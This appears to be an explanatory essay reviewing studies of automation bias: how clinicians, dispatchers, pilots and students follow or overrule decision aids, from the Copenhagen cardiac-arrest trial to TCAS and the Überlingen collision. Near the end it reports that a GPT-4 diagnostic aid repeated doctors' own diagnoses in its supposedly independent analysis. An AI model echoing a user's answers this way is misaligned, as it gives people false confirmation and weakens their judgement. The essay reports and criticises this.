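If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. They call this anchoring, meaning that a person's judgement shifts towards a number they have seen.

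Giving an aid half the weight is sensible when its estimate and the person's own are independent and of similar quality. Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually give advice less weight than they should, at about 0.3. But someone who averages by habit will also average in a bad estimate. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Confidence at the moment of decision is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked the advice.

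People can also recognise the right answer and still act on the wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images with AI estimates of risk, some of them wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had put the image in the correct category, the trainee still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI in 19.4% of cases. Trainees chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations. An experiment that asked only for a diagnosis would not have detected these mismatches between category and plan.

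All these doctors knew that they were in a study and that no patient would suffer. But *Black Box Warning* cites research on misread electrocardiograms in which, in 10% of cases, real patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice impaired the reasoning even of doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI.

### Doctors and call screeners who resisted

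*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. The study tested 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw what an AI system supposedly recommended and could revise the doses. Finally, the experimenters asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

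Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.) The nurse then tried up to three times to talk each doctor out of one decision about unsafe advice, and failed in 95% of cases. Two junior doctors changed from stopping the advice to accepting it.

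The doctors could clearly tell dangerous advice from acceptable advice, but they also stopped some safe recommendations. By these percentages, they stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones. Not every refusal of safe advice was a mistake, because nobody knows the best doses in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. Even so, a doctor who stops nearly three in ten safe recommendations would lose much of the benefit of a good aid.

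They may also have resisted less than the 83% suggests. Festor and colleagues found that the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Some doctors who would have stopped an extreme dose may still have moved their own dose part of the way towards it.

Among the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking recordings worked, doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe. They did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they probably caught the bad advice by comparing it with their own plan.

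People have also resisted wrong advice in a real job. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about suspected child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. A program shows them a risk score for the child, calculated from public records. For a time, a technical fault gave the program some wrong inputs, making some scores too high or too low. The staff's decisions changed after the program was introduced, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

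This evidence is more realistic than any of the simulations because the errors were unplanned and the staff were doing their normal work. It is also less controlled, because the fault did not occur at random. Calls with wrong scores may have differed from other calls in ways that affected the staff's decisions. The staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but they may still have followed many of them.

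### Why the rates differ so much

The share of wrong advice that people follow runs from nearly all of it in the cockpit to about a sixth in intensive care. Some of this spread comes from measurement:

| Study | Participants | Response to wrong advice | Judged first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | Followed 65% | No |
| Mosier and colleagues | Airline pilots | Virtually all shut down the engine | No |
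| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | Radiologists | Rated 55% to 80% of cases wrongly | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Right answer changed to wrong at a rate of about 7% | Yes, two weeks before |
| Festor and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors | Would have let 17% through | Yes |

The 7% in pathology excludes people whose initial judgement was wrong, while the mammography figures include people who would have been wrong without help. Neither is directly comparable with the share of instructions that students obeyed.

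Some of the remaining difference must come from how obvious the errors were. In the intensive-care study, the unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, such as a steep increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The false aneurysms looked like real ones, and they misled inexperienced readers. But people notice even an obvious error only if they check the advice against other information. The false fire message contradicted five other indicators, and Skitka's gauges were on the same screen as the wrong instructions.

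Making a judgement before seeing the advice seems to help, because it gives people something to compare the advice with. The two lowest rates in the table come from the two studies in which people committed to an answer first. Those studies differ from the others in many other ways, so the table is not proof that judging first lowered the rates. The child-welfare staff did not have to record a judgement before seeing the score, but they had heard the caller's account, which the program had not used, and so had their own grounds for doubting the score.

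The rate at which experimenters planted errors also matters, but the direction of its effect isn't obvious. A third of the recommendations in the intensive-care study were unsafe, and 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography study were wrong. Sánchez warns that systems in clinical use have far lower error rates, and that the size of the effect may not carry over to practice. But frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. Someone whose aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases may be more likely to follow that wrong advice than a volunteer who has just seen several errors.

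The total harm depends on how often the aid is wrong and how often its users follow the wrong advice. Suppose one aid is wrong in 1% of cases and its users follow 65% of its errors, while another is wrong in 10% of cases and its users follow 20%. Per 1,000 cases, the first would lead its users into 6.5 errors and the second into 20. A system can therefore be safe overall even if its users often follow wrong advice, provided the advice is seldom wrong. However, a low overall error rate does not show that the aid is safe in rare events, where it may be wrong much more often.

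Checking advice is harder in some jobs than in others. A doctor can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at that spot, but Sánchez argues that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. The difficulty also depends on what else the person has to do. A glance at a gauge takes about a second, but Skitka's students had to take their attention off a constantly moving target to do it. The intensive-care doctors had about seven minutes per patient, no other patients waiting and no time pressure, which Festor and colleagues concede is unlike a real unit. A pilot or a police officer in non-discretionary time works in conditions closer to the students', except that the task needing constant attention is the emergency itself.

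## When is it a mistake to overrule the aid?

The intensive-care doctors who stopped most of the unsafe recommendations also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The loss from rejecting safe advice depends on what people would have done without the aid, and the best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial in Copenhagen's emergency call centre.

### The Copenhagen trial

The program in the trial listens to each emergency call and recalculates every second the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. If this passes a threshold, an alert can appear on the dispatcher's main screen. An earlier test gave good reason to expect the program to help. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned an arrest. It recognised 84% of the arrests, compared with 72%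 for the dispatchers who took the calls. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It recognised 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed and missed 10 that they had recognised.

The trial began in September 2018 and randomized whether the dispatcher saw each alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they acted on it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

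| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (for recognition, P = .15). On average, the dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared, so seeing it saved them almost no time. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed.

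Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. That is probably right, but the trial's design also left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. Across all 1,110 cardiac arrests in the period, flagged or not, the program recognised 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%. The researchers, however, randomised only calls that the program had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls without seeing an alert. The largest possible gain was therefore 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a gain of 10. A rough calculation from the results gives a 95% confidence interval for the alerts' effect of about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so they may have helped a little but did not transform recognition.

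The same dispatchers also took calls in both groups. They may have learned from earlier alerts what to listen for, which would have improved their performance when the alert was hidden. Because the trial left out calls that triggered no alert, it could not show whether dispatchers listened less carefully when no alert appeared.

*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise arrests. This trial was the only randomised one.

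### Four false alerts for every true one

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but excluded 4,283 of them from the main comparison because the alerts were false. That made sense for measuring how often dispatchers recognised real arrests, but dispatchers still had to deal with false alerts in their work.

The program's accuracy figures show why there were so many. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned an arrest and 167,939 did not. It flagged 85.0% of the arrests, and its specificity was 97.4%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls:

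true alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366

positive predictive value = 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 18%

An alert raised the probability of an arrest from 0.7% to 18%, so it was highly informative even though it was wrong more than four times in five. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 56% of the time.

For half of its alerts to be true, the program would have to flag only about 0.56% of calls without an arrest, roughly a fifth of its actual rate, while still catching as many arrests.

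### When a doubtful alert is worth following

An alert can be worth following even if it is probably false. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, M the harm of missing a real event and F the harm of responding to a false one. Ignoring the alert causes an expected harm of p × M, and following it causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Following is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or M / F > (1 − p) / p

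With p at 17.8%, the right-hand side is about 4.6. A dispatcher who knows only that the alert has appeared should therefore follow it if a missed arrest is more than 4.6 times as bad as a false response. This condition is easily met for telephone CPR instructions, because unneeded compressions seldom do harm. If the two errors were equally harmful, an alert would be worth following only if it were more likely true than false.

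Dispatchers have information beyond the alert and would have recognised most of the true arrests without it. They also sent a full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts, presumably because many of those patients sounded very ill. The case for requiring dispatchers to obey alerts therefore depends on the remaining alerts, where obeying would have changed what the dispatcher did.

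Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 flagged arrests and gave less than a full response to 1,519 false alerts. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses to false alerts for each extra arrest recognised. About 3.4% of the alerts that dispatchers were inclined to overrule were true, so the threshold for M / F rises from 4.6 to 28.

It is harder to say whether a missed arrest is 28 times as bad as an unnecessary full response. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that always following the aid would have increased ambulance dispatches by a seemingly modest 2.7%, but each unnecessary response also occupies a vehicle with a physician, and another patient may have to wait for it. The trial did not measure these delays. Recognising an arrest also does not guarantee that the patient survives.

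On the other hand, the arrests that dispatchers miss may be especially important to catch. Between 30% and 60% of patients in cardiac arrest gasp or snore for a time after their heart stops, and Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that callers and dispatchers often mistake this for normal breathing. Dispatchers recognise these arrests less often, but these patients are more likely to survive than others in cardiac arrest.

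It is a mistake to overrule an alert on a vague impression when a miss would be far worse than a false response. The program's greater sensitivity alone does not make overruling it a mistake, and a dispatcher who can hear the patient talking has excellent grounds for ignoring the alert.

### What false alarms teach people

People seldom weigh alarms this way. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students respond to alarms of varying reliability while doing another task. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so they responded to about half the alarms if half were true.

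Probability matching, which means responding to alarms only as often as they prove true, is a poor strategy when people cannot tell which alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random 18% of Copenhagen-style alerts will miss 82% of the flagged arrests. If misses are harmful enough to justify responding to any of the alerts, it is better to respond to all of them. Otherwise, it is better to respond to none.

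False alarms can also make people trust an aid less when it is silent. In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley published an experiment in which 32 students tracked a target and monitored a system with the help of an imperfect aid. An aid prone to misses made students less willing to rely on it when it was silent. An aid prone to false alarms had the same effect, but it also made them less willing to act on its alarms and impaired their overall performance more than the miss-prone aid did.

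The same effect does not always appear in real work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were not slower to respond, and there was no sign that they ignored more of the true ones. In many cases they had acted before the alert came. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar and judge an alert at a glance, which the students could not do so easily.

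Nobody has shown which of these patterns explains what the dispatchers did in Copenhagen. They may have learned to discount the alerts, or they may have finished questioning the caller as usual before deciding. Blomberg and colleagues regretted not training them more, and also wanted a program with fewer false alerts. More training alone would not reduce the number of false alerts, which make up most of the total.

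### Pilots, whose rule is to obey

Airline pilots work under a stricter rule. Their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, signals the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon another aircraft could come too close. When both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange messages to keep their advisories compatible. If one crew is advised to climb, the other is advised to descend or at least not to climb.

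This coordination makes overruling the aid more dangerous, because a pilot who disobeys can cancel out the other pilot's correct response. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and one is advised to climb and the other to descend, both at 1,500 feet a minute. If both comply for 20 seconds, each moves 500 feet and they end up 1,000 feet apart. If one stays level, they end up 500 feet apart. If one goes the wrong way at the same speed, they are still at the same height.

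That happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board, bound for Barcelona, was converging at 36,000 feet with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flown by two pilots. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
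|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot begins a descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are descending on a TCAS advisory |
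| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the TCAS advisory. A copilot pointed out that it called for a climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's mistaken instruction to descend had come first, and the pilot was already pushing the control column forward in the second when TCAS told them to climb. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, so some of their attention went to looking for it.

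BFU names two immediate causes: the crew descended against the advisory, and the controller noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. The investigators also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

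The danger was already known. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that American rules clearly put TCAS ahead of the controller. He also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 between two airliners carrying 677 people in total, when a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory.

According to FlightGlobal, the BFU concluded that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. ICAO now requires this, though OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, gives hitting terrain and stalling as examples of dangers that justify an exception. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can reverse an advisory if the other aircraft's movements defeat it.

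### Do pilots obey now?

The European radar study that classed only 38% of advisories as followed also found that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* repeats both figures in a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers to their members. If a third of pilots really did the opposite of what the system advised, the rule written after Überlingen would have largely failed.

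In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) scored advisories from the same data by two methods and got different results. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The second allows the pilot five seconds to react and accounts for the aircraft's previous vertical speed and how quickly that speed can change.

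| Eight seconds after the advisory | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time and starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |

The gap arises mainly because about 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off. A pilot who was climbing fast and has begun to slow the climb is still going up after eight seconds, and the strict method counts this as a response in the opposite direction. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that it overcounts opposite responses. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found a similar contrast between measures: pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration.

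Even the more lenient method shows a serious problem with advisories to climb or descend. After eight seconds, pilots were following only about three in ten correctly. In nearly four in ten cases they were moving the right way but too weakly, and in almost a quarter they had made no measurable response. In the closest encounters, pilots who followed a descend advisory correctly, as judged by the strict method, had an average vertical separation of 407 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 295 feet for those who responded too weakly and 60 feet for those who went the opposite way. These averages are based on four, twelve and two cases respectively, but their order is what one would expect.

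The radar data contain only 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one per 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every nine years, so the weak responses may be due as much to lack of practice as to distrust.

Some pilots overrule the system on purpose. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, conducted with the airline association IATA, in which 15% of advisories were not followed. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. This can't be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

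Many advisories may also seem unnecessary. A typical level-off advisory comes when two aircraft are quickly approaching neighbouring altitudes and would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart anyway. To the pilot, this is much like a false alarm. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots delay their response until they reach the altitude the controller assigned. But a pilot cannot be sure that the other crew will level off too.

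Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace and another that helps crews follow them. Both make sense if pilots must obey an advisory without judging whether it is right, because the remaining errors are then mostly slow or weak responses, which automation can help with.

### When the AI is better at the job

TCAS has information that pilots lack. Professionals might find it harder to defer to an AI that does their own job better, and a 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* suggests that dispatchers may soon face this. ChatCPR is an open-source AI agent that coaches a bystander through resuscitation. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes how the researchers compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in 12 real emergency calls.

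The dispatchers covered 85% of the basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and ChatCPR covered 100%. On a fuller checklist, which included letting the chest rise completely between compressions, the dispatchers scored 63% and ChatCPR 99%. General-purpose AI models had averaged 90% and 70% on the two checklists in simulated emergencies. Co-author John Ayers says in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that the comparison was blind and that ChatCPR failed only one item in one call, when it asked about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order.

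These results show that ChatCPR gives more complete instructions, but not that it would save more patients. The developers built it from dispatcher training materials and tested it against guideline checklists, so it was well prepared for this test. The callers in the recordings were talking to a dispatcher, so no frightened caller had to follow ChatCPR's instructions. More complete instructions may also take longer to give. Because the researchers chose calls in which the dispatcher had given CPR instructions, the comparison did not test whether ChatCPR would recognise the arrests that dispatchers miss.

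When an aid is clearly more accurate than a professional, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Suppose that there are two possible answers, the aid gives the right one in 95% of cases and the professional in 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The aid is right and the professional wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The aid is therefore right in about 77% of disagreements. Professionals who always defer to it reach 95% accuracy, compared with 85% for those who always overrule it. To do better than 95%, they must pick out disagreements in which they are more likely to be right than the aid.

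People can be right to overrule an aid if they have information that the aid lacks. A dispatcher may hear in a caller's voice that they have not understood an instruction, or learn that the patient is lying on a soft bed. Without such information, confidence in one's own judgement is a weak reason to overrule a better aid. Whether the aid is better also depends on the kind of error. In the 2014 recordings, the Copenhagen program was right in 117 of its 127 disagreements with dispatchers about real cardiac arrests, but dispatchers were right more often about calls in which there was no arrest.

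Ayers and his colleagues propose using ChatCPR to support dispatchers rather than replace them, after trials in real emergencies. The results from Copenhagen are a reason for caution about that arrangement. The AI outperformed the dispatchers there too, but giving them its alerts made little difference.

### Obey, check or ignore

A person in non-discretionary time cannot estimate probabilities and weigh harms, so an organisation has to settle on a standing rule beforehand. (Zwaan and colleagues have proposed a framework for when to defer to an aid.)

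It is better to follow the aid when there is no time for a useful check, the aid has better information than the person, and responding to a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a real danger. The case for following it is stronger if other people's safety depends on everyone responding in the same way. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on aircraft, meets all these conditions. A needless climb, for example, usually does little harm. Pilots still need exceptions for dangers the aid cannot detect, but these should be few and specific enough to recognise immediately.

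Checking an alert before acting on it is better when acting on a false alert could do serious harm and the person has independent evidence to check. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine could have looked at five other indicators of a fire. The check must also be quick enough to resolve the question in time. The Tupolev's crew spent part of their last half-minute trying to locate the other aircraft, but they could not have determined from its position whether to climb or descend.

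The two rules can apply to different parts of one response. As soon as a cardiac arrest alert appears, a dispatcher could ask again whether the patient is awake and exactly how they are breathing, then tell the caller to start compressions unless the answers clearly rule out an arrest. If physicians' vehicles are scarce, the dispatcher could wait for those answers before sending one. Asking would take seconds, and these questions best separate true alerts from false ones.

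Ignoring alerts is a sensible rule only if acting on the ones people would otherwise dismiss does more harm than good overall. In that case, the organisation should raise the alert threshold or switch the alerts off. If it leaves them on and lets people learn to ignore them, people will still have that habit when an alert is right.

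## Does the way advice is shown change what people do?

An organisation that has told its staff when to follow an aid must still decide how to present the advice. The aid can describe the problem or name an action, and it can leave most of the work to the person or do most of it. The advice can come before or after the person has made a judgement, with or without reasons or a rating of how likely it is to be right. Experimenters have tested all of these choices, but seldom with as little time as people would have in an emergency.

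### Naming the problem or naming the action

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, and the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who confuses the two makes the stall worse. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back and raising the flaps.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder used this problem to compare status and command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that told the pilots how to respond, and the third had no aid. The aid was right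 70% of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, a paper that Sarter co-wrote, give the stall rates. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong. If those rates held across all the approaches with ice, the aid did more harm than good overall:

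stalls with the aid = 0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%

The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for pilots using it to do as well as those without it. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to follow a more reliable aid more readily, even when it is wrong.

The published rates combine the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that with either display, wrong information left pilots worse off than having no aid. It was especially harmful with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute the harm mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

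*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulated battle experiment that gave a sharper contrast. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published the experiment the same year. Participants used a map of enemy and friendly units to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. An information aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Of three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, another showed the best three and the third showed only the best one. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

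When the advice was right, all the aids made decisions more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that named a single pairing helped most. The decision aids also made people significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. Showing people several options did not protect them when the aid ranked those options. Accuracy fell more with the aid that was right 80% of the time than with the one that was right 60%.

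Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think the information aid did less harm because its users still had the raw facts and had to weigh the options themselves. The difference may also be partly due to what counts as wrong advice, because someone using a list with a mistake in it still has to make a decision, whereas a recommendation of the wrong target is already a wrong answer.

A status display offers less protection when the problem it describes suggests only one response, as did the false fire warning that misled Mosier's pilots. The pilots in the icing experiment also needed only one more step to get from "ice on the tail" to the wrong recovery.

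The icing researchers differed slightly on which display to use. Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues thought a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if the response is sometimes wrong. They preferred a status display when a wrong action would do very severe harm or the pilot has more time.

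A display that tells pilots what to do is better suited to decisions they can't delay, because a correct diagnosis is of little use to a pilot who has no time to work out the response. Collision avoidance is one example, and pilots already have a command display for it. The hardest case is an irreversible action that somebody must take within seconds. If an aid should show only the situation when an action is irreversible, it should do so here too, and the designer has to accept that some people will act too late.

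### How much the aid does

An aid's degree of automation is the amount of work it takes over. The degree rises when the aid takes on a later stage of the task, for example by recommending a treatment as well as diagnosing the illness. It also rises when the aid does more within one stage, for example by naming the best option instead of listing three.

The main evidence on the effects of the degree of automation is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When the automation failed, people who had relied on a higher degree of it did worse and had a poorer grasp of what the system was doing. Wickens compares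 this pattern to a falling tree.

The losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The icing and battle experiments agree with this, but they are not independent confirmation because both are among the 18. The meta-analysis also compared rankings rather than sizes of effect, so it shows that gains in routine work tend to come with losses at failure, but not how large a loss to expect for a given gain. Its main measure of failure was how well people coped when the automation stopped working altogether, which is a different problem from wrong advice.

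Manzey and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong advice. They trained 56 engineering students for several hours to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, where valves could stick or leak and sensors could fail. A quarter of the students worked without an aid. The others had one of three aids, which all gave the same diagnosis of each fault. One gave only the diagnosis, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out the actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next.

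| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, then carries out the actions | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified that last fault correctly, so the aids caused many errors. The number of errors did not differ significantly with the degree of automation, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. This result makes sense because all three aids presented the wrong diagnosis in the same way. Whether people believe a diagnosis may depend little on what the aid does afterwards.

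Users of the most automated aid identified faults about eight seconds faster, although it gave them no extra help with identification. They apparently gained some of this time by checking less. When a full check meant operating the controls and watching the result, they often skipped that step. They were also the only aided group that did not get better at controlling the system by hand.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. In a follow-up experiment, five students checked everything and still followed a wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had just seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".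 Designers therefore cannot assume that people will notice contradictory evidence just because they have opened it.

Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and professionals may respond differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. With more automation, the crews were no worse at dealing with failures and were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

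In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the aid, a computerised guide to operating procedures, never failed. It kept working while a valve in the plant failed, so one would expect it to help. They add that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of touch as automation increased. These strong objections remove the counter-evidence, but they don't show that the trade-off holds for experienced operators in real work. Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still unsettled.

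When people have only seconds to act, more automation may be the only way to save time. The students took 20 to 30 seconds to identify a fault even when they were shown a diagnosis, and a pilot has about that long between a collision-avoidance advisory and the closest approach. An aid that waits for someone to verify its diagnosis would be too slow in that situation.

### Who judges first

In earlier studies, people who made their own judgement before seeing the advice were the least likely to follow wrong advice, but the order may not have been the reason. Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied the order deliberately in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026).

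In the trial, 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's list of possible diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI then compared its analysis with the doctor's, pointed out where they differed and criticised each diagnosis.

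Doctors who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%. Doctors with only conventional resources averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the rounded median). The AI's score was not significantly different from those of the doctors who used it, so there is no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

The 75% is the average of the initial answers from the doctors who saw the AI second. Some of their rise to 82% may therefore come from looking at the case again, which can help even without new advice. The 85% comes from different doctors, who may have been slightly better or worse to begin with.

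The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would determine what happens to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive before doctors have finished their own assessment.

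That is an advantage when the AI is better than the doctors, as it was here. It would be a disadvantage in cases where the AI is wrong, which the trial was not designed to test separately. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, so the AI sometimes led them away from a better answer they had already committed to. The trial therefore does not contradict the idea that judging first protects people from wrong advice, but it shows that this protection may have a drawback, since people will sometimes keep their own answer when the advice was better.

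The doctors also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% when the AI answered first. The AI's next steps completely overlapped with the doctor's in 52% of cases when the doctor answered first and 24% when the AI did.

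An AI that sees the doctor's diagnoses before doing its own analysis is less valuable as a second opinion. Its agreement will make the doctor more confident, although it may only be repeating what the doctor typed. Agreement would mean more if designers had the AI complete its analysis without the doctor's answer, and showed it only after the doctor had answered.

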